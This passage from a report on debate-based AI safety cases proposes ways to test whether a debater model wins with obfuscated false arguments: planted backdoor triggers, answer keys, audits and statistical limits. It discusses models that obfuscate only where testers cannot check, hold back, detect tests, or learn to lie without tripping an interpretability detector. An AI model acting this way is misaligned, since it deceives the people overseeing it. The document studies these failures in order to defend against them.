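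The other idea is to reuse the evidence for the earlier claims. A method for finding situations where the model would behave badly, developed as part of an exploration guarantee, could also supply training data that resembles deployment. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about serious matters, so the remaining errors would be minor. That may be true of ordinary misjudgements, but obfuscated arguments don't depend on the judge making a mistake, so there is no reason to expect fewer of them where the consequences are worse.

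Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed to make later high-stakes systems safe. But the stakes of that research depend on how the company uses it as well as on where the agent works. Staff can recover from a false result in a paper if they use the paper only to choose their next experiment. But if they use it to decide that a much more capable model has no hidden trigger and is ready for release, a single obfuscated error could cause the harm that the datacentre was built to prevent.

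## What evidence would show obfuscation to be absent or harmless

A developer who relies on debate could claim that obfuscated arguments don't occur on the questions staff actually ask, that they occur but earn too little reward to be worth making, or that they sometimes succeed but don't cause unacceptable harm.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
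| Obfuscated arguments do not occur on deployment questions | Trials with a secret answer key, in which debaters gain by winning with false answers; a measured detection rate for audits | The model obfuscates only where testers cannot check the answer | No published trial found |
| They occur but do not pay | A proof for the protocol in use; measurements of the sensitivity of arguments, Bob's calibration and Alice's payoff | The trained Bob is weaker than the Bob in the proof | Two protocols with proofs; no trial of either with language models found |
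| They sometimes succeed but cannot cause unacceptable harm | Data on how errors cluster and how severe they are; the number of bad actions a disaster requires | Errors concentrate in the runs and decisions that matter most | An outline of the calculation, with no measured values |

The developer can make different claims about different kinds of questions. Obfuscation may be impossible when comparing the speed of two programs. It is clearly possible when checking a model for hidden triggers, so there the developer would have to argue that obfuscation doesn't help a debater win or that it does little harm.

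### Questions with a secret answer key

The claim that obfuscated arguments don't occur already has evidence against it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation emerged naturally in the human debates of 2020, and they think training is likely to drift towards it in some settings.

To test for obfuscation, testers need questions where they know the answer and the location of the flaw, while the debaters can recognise a false answer but can't easily find the flaw in the argument for it. Testers can create such a question by multiplying two secret primes, and they can set the difficulty by choosing the length of the primes. Bob can try every candidate factor if the primes have three digits, but he has no feasible way to search if they have 300. The testers would increase the length step by step and record how often Alice wins by claiming that the product is prime.

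Arithmetic is very different from AI research, so the testers should also plant flaws in realistic material. They could train a model to misbehave when its input contains a random string, or change one line of an evaluation script, and then ask a research question whose answer depends on the change. They should pair each flawed case with a version without the flaw, for which the same long argument is correct, because otherwise a judge who distrusts every long argument would pass the test.

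Testers could also use questions small enough to run the full debate tree, M. If each claim splits into 20 parts for three rounds, the tree has 8,000 end points, and a model of human judgement could be used to judge all of them. Comparing M's results with the debate's would test C3.4 directly. The testers would have to limit Bob's computing power, because otherwise he could search a tree of that size himself.

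The debaters must also have a reason to obfuscate. AISI says that failing to find a problem counts as evidence only if there is a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the attackers were capable and well motivated. Alice is the attacker in this test, so she should train on debates where she has to defend false answers and is rewarded for winning. The testers should first run ordinary recursive debate, where theory predicts that obfuscation succeeds. If Alice doesn't learn to obfuscate even there, her failure to do so under a better protocol is very weak evidence that the protocol prevents obfuscation.

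### Unfindable flaws and missed flaws

When a false answer wins, the testers can use the answer key to work out why:

1. They read the transcript. If Bob named the flaw and the judge ignored him, the judge was at fault.
2. They check what probability Bob gave the answer before the debate. If he thought it was true, he may simply have lacked knowledge of the subject.
3. They give copies of Bob, and some other models, ten and then a hundred times as much computation to look for the flaw. If one finds it with modest extra effort, Bob missed it.
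4. They train another copy of Bob on planted flaws from different questions, using the key to show him what good objections look like. If he then finds the flaw, he either lacked practice or was holding back.
5. They offer a copy of Alice a reward for pointing to the flaw. If she can, she knew something that Bob didn't, which is a different problem from obfuscation.

If nobody finds the flaw, the testers can reasonably label the argument obfuscated, at least for debaters with that much computing power. Step 4 is possible only because the flaws are planted.

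The number of yes-or-no hints Bob needs to find the flaw would give a finer measure of how well he could locate it on his own. Ten hints are enough to identify any single step in an argument with 1,024 steps, so if Bob needs nine or ten, he had almost no idea where the flaw was, whereas if he needs only two, he was already looking in roughly the right places.

These tests are better at refuting the claim than at supporting it. A single obfuscated argument about a planted trigger would show that the model can produce such arguments. If none appeared, that could be because the model detected that it was being tested, or because the planted flaws might differ from those that arise in real research.

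### What 300 audited debates can show

Suppose the testers audit 300 randomly chosen debates and find no obfuscated arguments. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of this size would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If the audit detects only half of the cases, the limit doubles to about 2%.

| Share of obfuscated arguments the audit detects | Highest rate consistent with finding none in 300 debates |
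|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% |

An ordinary audit is probably weak evidence that obfuscation is absent. If debaters with a strong incentive to find a flaw can't find it, an auditor with similar abilities who reads the transcript is unlikely to do better. Suppose that 10% of accepted papers contain an obfuscated false argument and an auditor would notice 5% of these. After a paper passes the audit, the chance that it contains such an argument falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. If the auditor would notice 90%, it falls to about 1%. Auditors need some advantage over the debaters to reach that level, such as an answer key, much more computing power or information that became available after the debate.

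The detection rate is also uncertain. The testers could mix 20 planted cases into the audit and see how many the auditors find. If they find ten, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 30%. That would raise the limit from 2% to about 3.3%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones a trained model hides.

The table assumes the 300 debates are independent. If they cover only 30 questions, and debates about the same question always turn out the same way, the audit is effectively a sample of 30, and the limit is about 10% even with perfect detection. A low average can also hide a high rate of obfuscation on the questions that matter most. If 2% of questions are about hidden triggers, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Finding no obfuscation in six debates is consistent with a rate of nearly 40% on that kind of question. The testers should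 therefore sample the most vulnerable kinds of question heavily and report the results for each kind separately.

Even a 1% limit is too loose for the agent in the sketch. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run, a 1% rate means ten obfuscated errors per run. To lower the limit to one error in ten runs, the testers would have to audit about 30,000 debates and find no obfuscated errors, using an audit that would catch every one that occurred.

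Experts could audit debates on questions they can already answer, with less knowledgeable people acting as judges. This setup is called sandwiching. AISI calls such tests only approximate. One reason is that experts can check the answers to these questions, while obfuscation matters most on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Answers that arrive later

Some research questions can be checked later. For example, an agent might use small experiments to predict the result of a large training run that finishes three months afterward. The developer should save the transcripts and copies of both debaters so that, if an accepted answer proves false, testers can find out whether the saved copy of Bob could have found the flaw.

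Answers that become known later let staff check the agent's work on real deployment questions, which artificial tests can't do, but only on some of those questions. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 papers, and a year later staff can check 100 of them and all are correct. The error rate among papers that can be checked within a year is then probably below 3%, but staff have learned little about the other 900.

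Late evidence is also better at refuting claims than confirming them. For example, if a paper says a model has no hidden trigger, misbehaviour after release can refute that claim, but good behaviour doesn't confirm it, because perhaps nobody has typed the trigger phrase yet.

### Measuring whether obfuscation pays

The claim that obfuscation gives no advantage is more promising because a proof can cover questions that nobody can check. The developer must then show that the trained system meets the proof's assumptions, some of which are measurable.

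The sensitivity of arguments is the easiest property to measure. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob calculates it at every step from Alice's answers and the rule that combines the subclaims. A developer could give the agent several hundred past research questions and record how many have an argument within the limit. With 20 subclaims there are about a million possible groups of errors, so the calculation is feasible unless a claim has many more subclaims and an irregular rule. But the result is reliable only if the rule is valid. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily tell whether it is, and they allow the protocol to reject rules that are correct but hard to verify. The developer could test that assumption by having several experts review the same rules independently and seeing how often they agree.

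Bob's calibration, meaning how well his probabilities match the truth, matters in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest obtaining the probabilities either by sampling several answers from the model or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". Alice may be able to exploit Bob's estimates even if the claims he rates at 75% are true 75% of the time. He might rate every interval in the primality example at 75% and be right on average, but Alice can profit by betting against him if she knows that factors tend to fall in the highest interval. A better test than checking the average is to let Alice bet against Bob's probabilities on planted questions and see whether she makes money.

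Such a test can show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, but it can't confirm that they are accurate enough for the soundness proof to apply. In the earlier example with an honest reward of 1/64, two rounds of splitting and a tolerance of 0.1%, the proof allows a mismatch of only about three parts in a million between Bob's probabilities and the truth, as measured by any test Alice could apply. If the outcome of a single bet has a standard deviation of half a point, the testers would need about 26 billion bets to measure a difference that small.

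Alice's payoff is easier to measure because it combines all these errors into one number. The soundness theorem implies that if she earns 97% of the reward that an honest Alice is guaranteed, she answers at least about 97% of questions correctly, minus Bob's small margin. With the same figures, measuring her average reward to within one percentage point of the honest level would take about ten million debates. A large developer could run that many with a model as the judge.

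The payoff is informative only if Bob is about as good as the Bob in the proof, and this is the hardest assumption to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can't run their procedure for constructing Bob because it needs the true answer to every subclaim. But testers who plant questions by choosing the primes know which interval contains a factor, so they could run an approximate version on those questions and compare its Bob with the one produced by ordinary training. If the constructed Bob lowers Alice's reward much further, the trained Bob is too weak. If they perform equally well, that is good evidence that the trained Bob is strong enough for arithmetic, but weaker evidence that he is strong enough for research.

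Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest asking both debaters to read an argument step by step and say how likely each claim is to be true. A developer could use this to look for obfuscation. If both debaters are sure that the conclusion is false but neither finds any single step unlikely, the argument closely fits the definition of an obfuscated argument. The method wouldn't flag false conclusions that both debaters believe, and it relies on them to report their estimates honestly.

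A training experiment would test the whole claim. Researchers would first teach Alice to win by obfuscating, then continue training some copies of her under ordinary recursive debate and others under one of the newer protocols. If the proofs describe real training well, only the second group should stop making false arguments. A clear difference between the groups on several kinds of planted question would be the best available evidence that obfuscation doesn't help Alice win under the newer protocol.

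### How errors cluster and how much harm they do

A developer who accepts that some obfuscated arguments will succeed has to show that too few of them occur together to cause a disaster. The average error rate isn't enough to show this, because errors may cluster. Testers need to audit whole runs, including every action the agent took, and record how the errors are distributed.

Showing that a disastrous run is unlikely takes far more data than estimating an average. Suppose a disaster requires 20 bad actions in one run, and testers audit 50 complete runs without finding any that reach 20. With 1,000 actions per run, they have checked 50,000 actions, but the chance that a run reaches 20 could still be nearly 6%. They would need about 3,000 runs, or three million actions, with no run reaching 20 to show that the chance is below one in a thousand. These figures assume that the audit recognises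 every obfuscated error.

Data alone therefore can't support the very low probabilities required when the possible harm is severe. The developer also has to argue that the set-up prevents one bad run from causing a disaster, for instance because staff never act on a single paper. To test this, a red team (people paid to attack the system) could try to change a real decision by inserting false claims into as few papers as possible. If one paper is enough, far fewer bad actions are needed to cause a disaster than the developer hoped.

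Testers would also have to measure how severe the errors are. Buhl and colleagues hope that errors are rarer where the consequences are worse. Testers could give the agent pairs of questions that are equally hard but differ in what depends on the answer, such as whether a trigger is present in a small test model or in one about to be released. If obfuscated errors are just as common on the more important questions, that hope is unfounded. If they are more common there, the agent may be choosing where to make them.

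Buhl and colleagues also think that a developer with a theorem limiting the error rate should put significant weight on the possibility that the system isn't seriously misaligned. If so, its remaining errors would be less likely to serve a common purpose, though they could still cluster.

### Combining independent evidence

Like Buhl and colleagues, UK AISI wants to combine the theoretical guarantee with other evidence, including tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internals. It thinks empirical evidence from current models may be too weak on its own, because the developer needs to know about future models.

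The benefit of combining methods depends on how far they fail for different reasons, as with repeated debates about one paper. Suppose three methods each miss a dishonest system 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. But if 10% of dishonest systems would get past every method for the same reason, the combined failure rate can't fall below 10%, however many methods the developer adds. With obfuscation, the likely shared reason is that nobody can tell whether a research result is correct, which makes debate, human audits and behavioural tests for sabotage all less reliable.

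Studying model internals could help because it doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. If Alice claimed that RSA-2048 is prime and researchers could read from her internals that she expects this to be false, they would catch the lie without factoring the number. This would be useful in many cases of obfuscation, since the debaters usually know there is an error but can't locate it. It wouldn't help when Alice believes her own false argument.

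The developer would have to show that the tool works, and could test it on planted questions. AISI distinguishes between using interpretability only to detect misalignment, with a red team or other evidence to support its accuracy, and using it to remove misalignment. Developers making a safety case have good reason to keep at least one detector out of training. If they penalize Alice whenever the detector flags her, she may learn to lie without triggering it, and it would then no longer provide independent evidence.

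A new experiment that doesn't rely on a paper's argument also provides independent evidence, though both studies could still share a mistaken assumption.

Other evidence can make up for moderate doubts about a step in the safety case, such as whether a proof contains a mistake, but it is much less able to replace a missing step. Without a protocol that penalizes obfuscation, the developer would have to rely on behavioural tests and model internals for the questions where behavioural tests are weakest and tools for reading internals are still unproven.

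### Criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises how AI researchers use safety cases in general and mostly discusses frameworks broader than the debate sketch. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from design to decommissioning and relies on continuing risk management. Engineers list the events that could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the others. A named person then has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further. The paper finds too little about these steps in AI safety cases. The danger is "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made.

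This criticism applies to the evidence on obfuscation. A test result covers only the model tested. The agent in the sketch keeps learning during deployment, so it could pass in June and have learned to obfuscate by September. The developer would need to repeat the tests after major updates and decide in advance which results would stop the deployment. A named manager would also have to accept the remaining risk in writing, which would make it harder to ignore the difference between a 1% and a 10% limit on hidden errors.

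The sketch covers training and deployment but doesn't fully analyze hazards or remaining risk. In effect, AISI had already partly answered this criticism in 2024, when it wrote that most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments, however much structure a safety case has.

Both sides are partly right. A list of hazards would remind a developer to look for obfuscated arguments but wouldn't help find them. The critique concedes that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may work poorly for AI systems. Its worked example lists debate training as a possible safeguard against deceptive models but leaves the measured benefit as "X%".

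The critique also responds to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. It replies that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. On obfuscation, at least, both positions would lead to running the tests next, because until then a developer has very little evidence to put into a safety case.

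### Research the institute has called for and funded

UK AISI planned to break proposals such as debate into separate problems and pay specialists from other fields to solve them. It estimated that the problems already identified were enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. It called for new ways of evaluating alignment methods, as well as the dataset for testing whether obfuscation emerges.

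The main funding programme, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, has government, industry and philanthropic backers and offers grants of up to £1 million. Many of the programme's listed research questions concern debate and related methods of oversight, but UK AISI says this reflects what its teams and partners had worked on, not a view that these areas matter more. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and cognitive science. These totals don't show how much of the money went to work on obfuscated arguments.

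UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says applications should reopen in summer 2026, but the programme's main page says a similar round is unlikely in 2026. The main page adds that the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

A first version of the test for obfuscation would not need a large grant, because a program can multiply primes, plant triggers and alter scripts, and record the correct answers as it does so. It would cost more to train debaters until they are good enough at exploiting the rules for a negative result to be informative.
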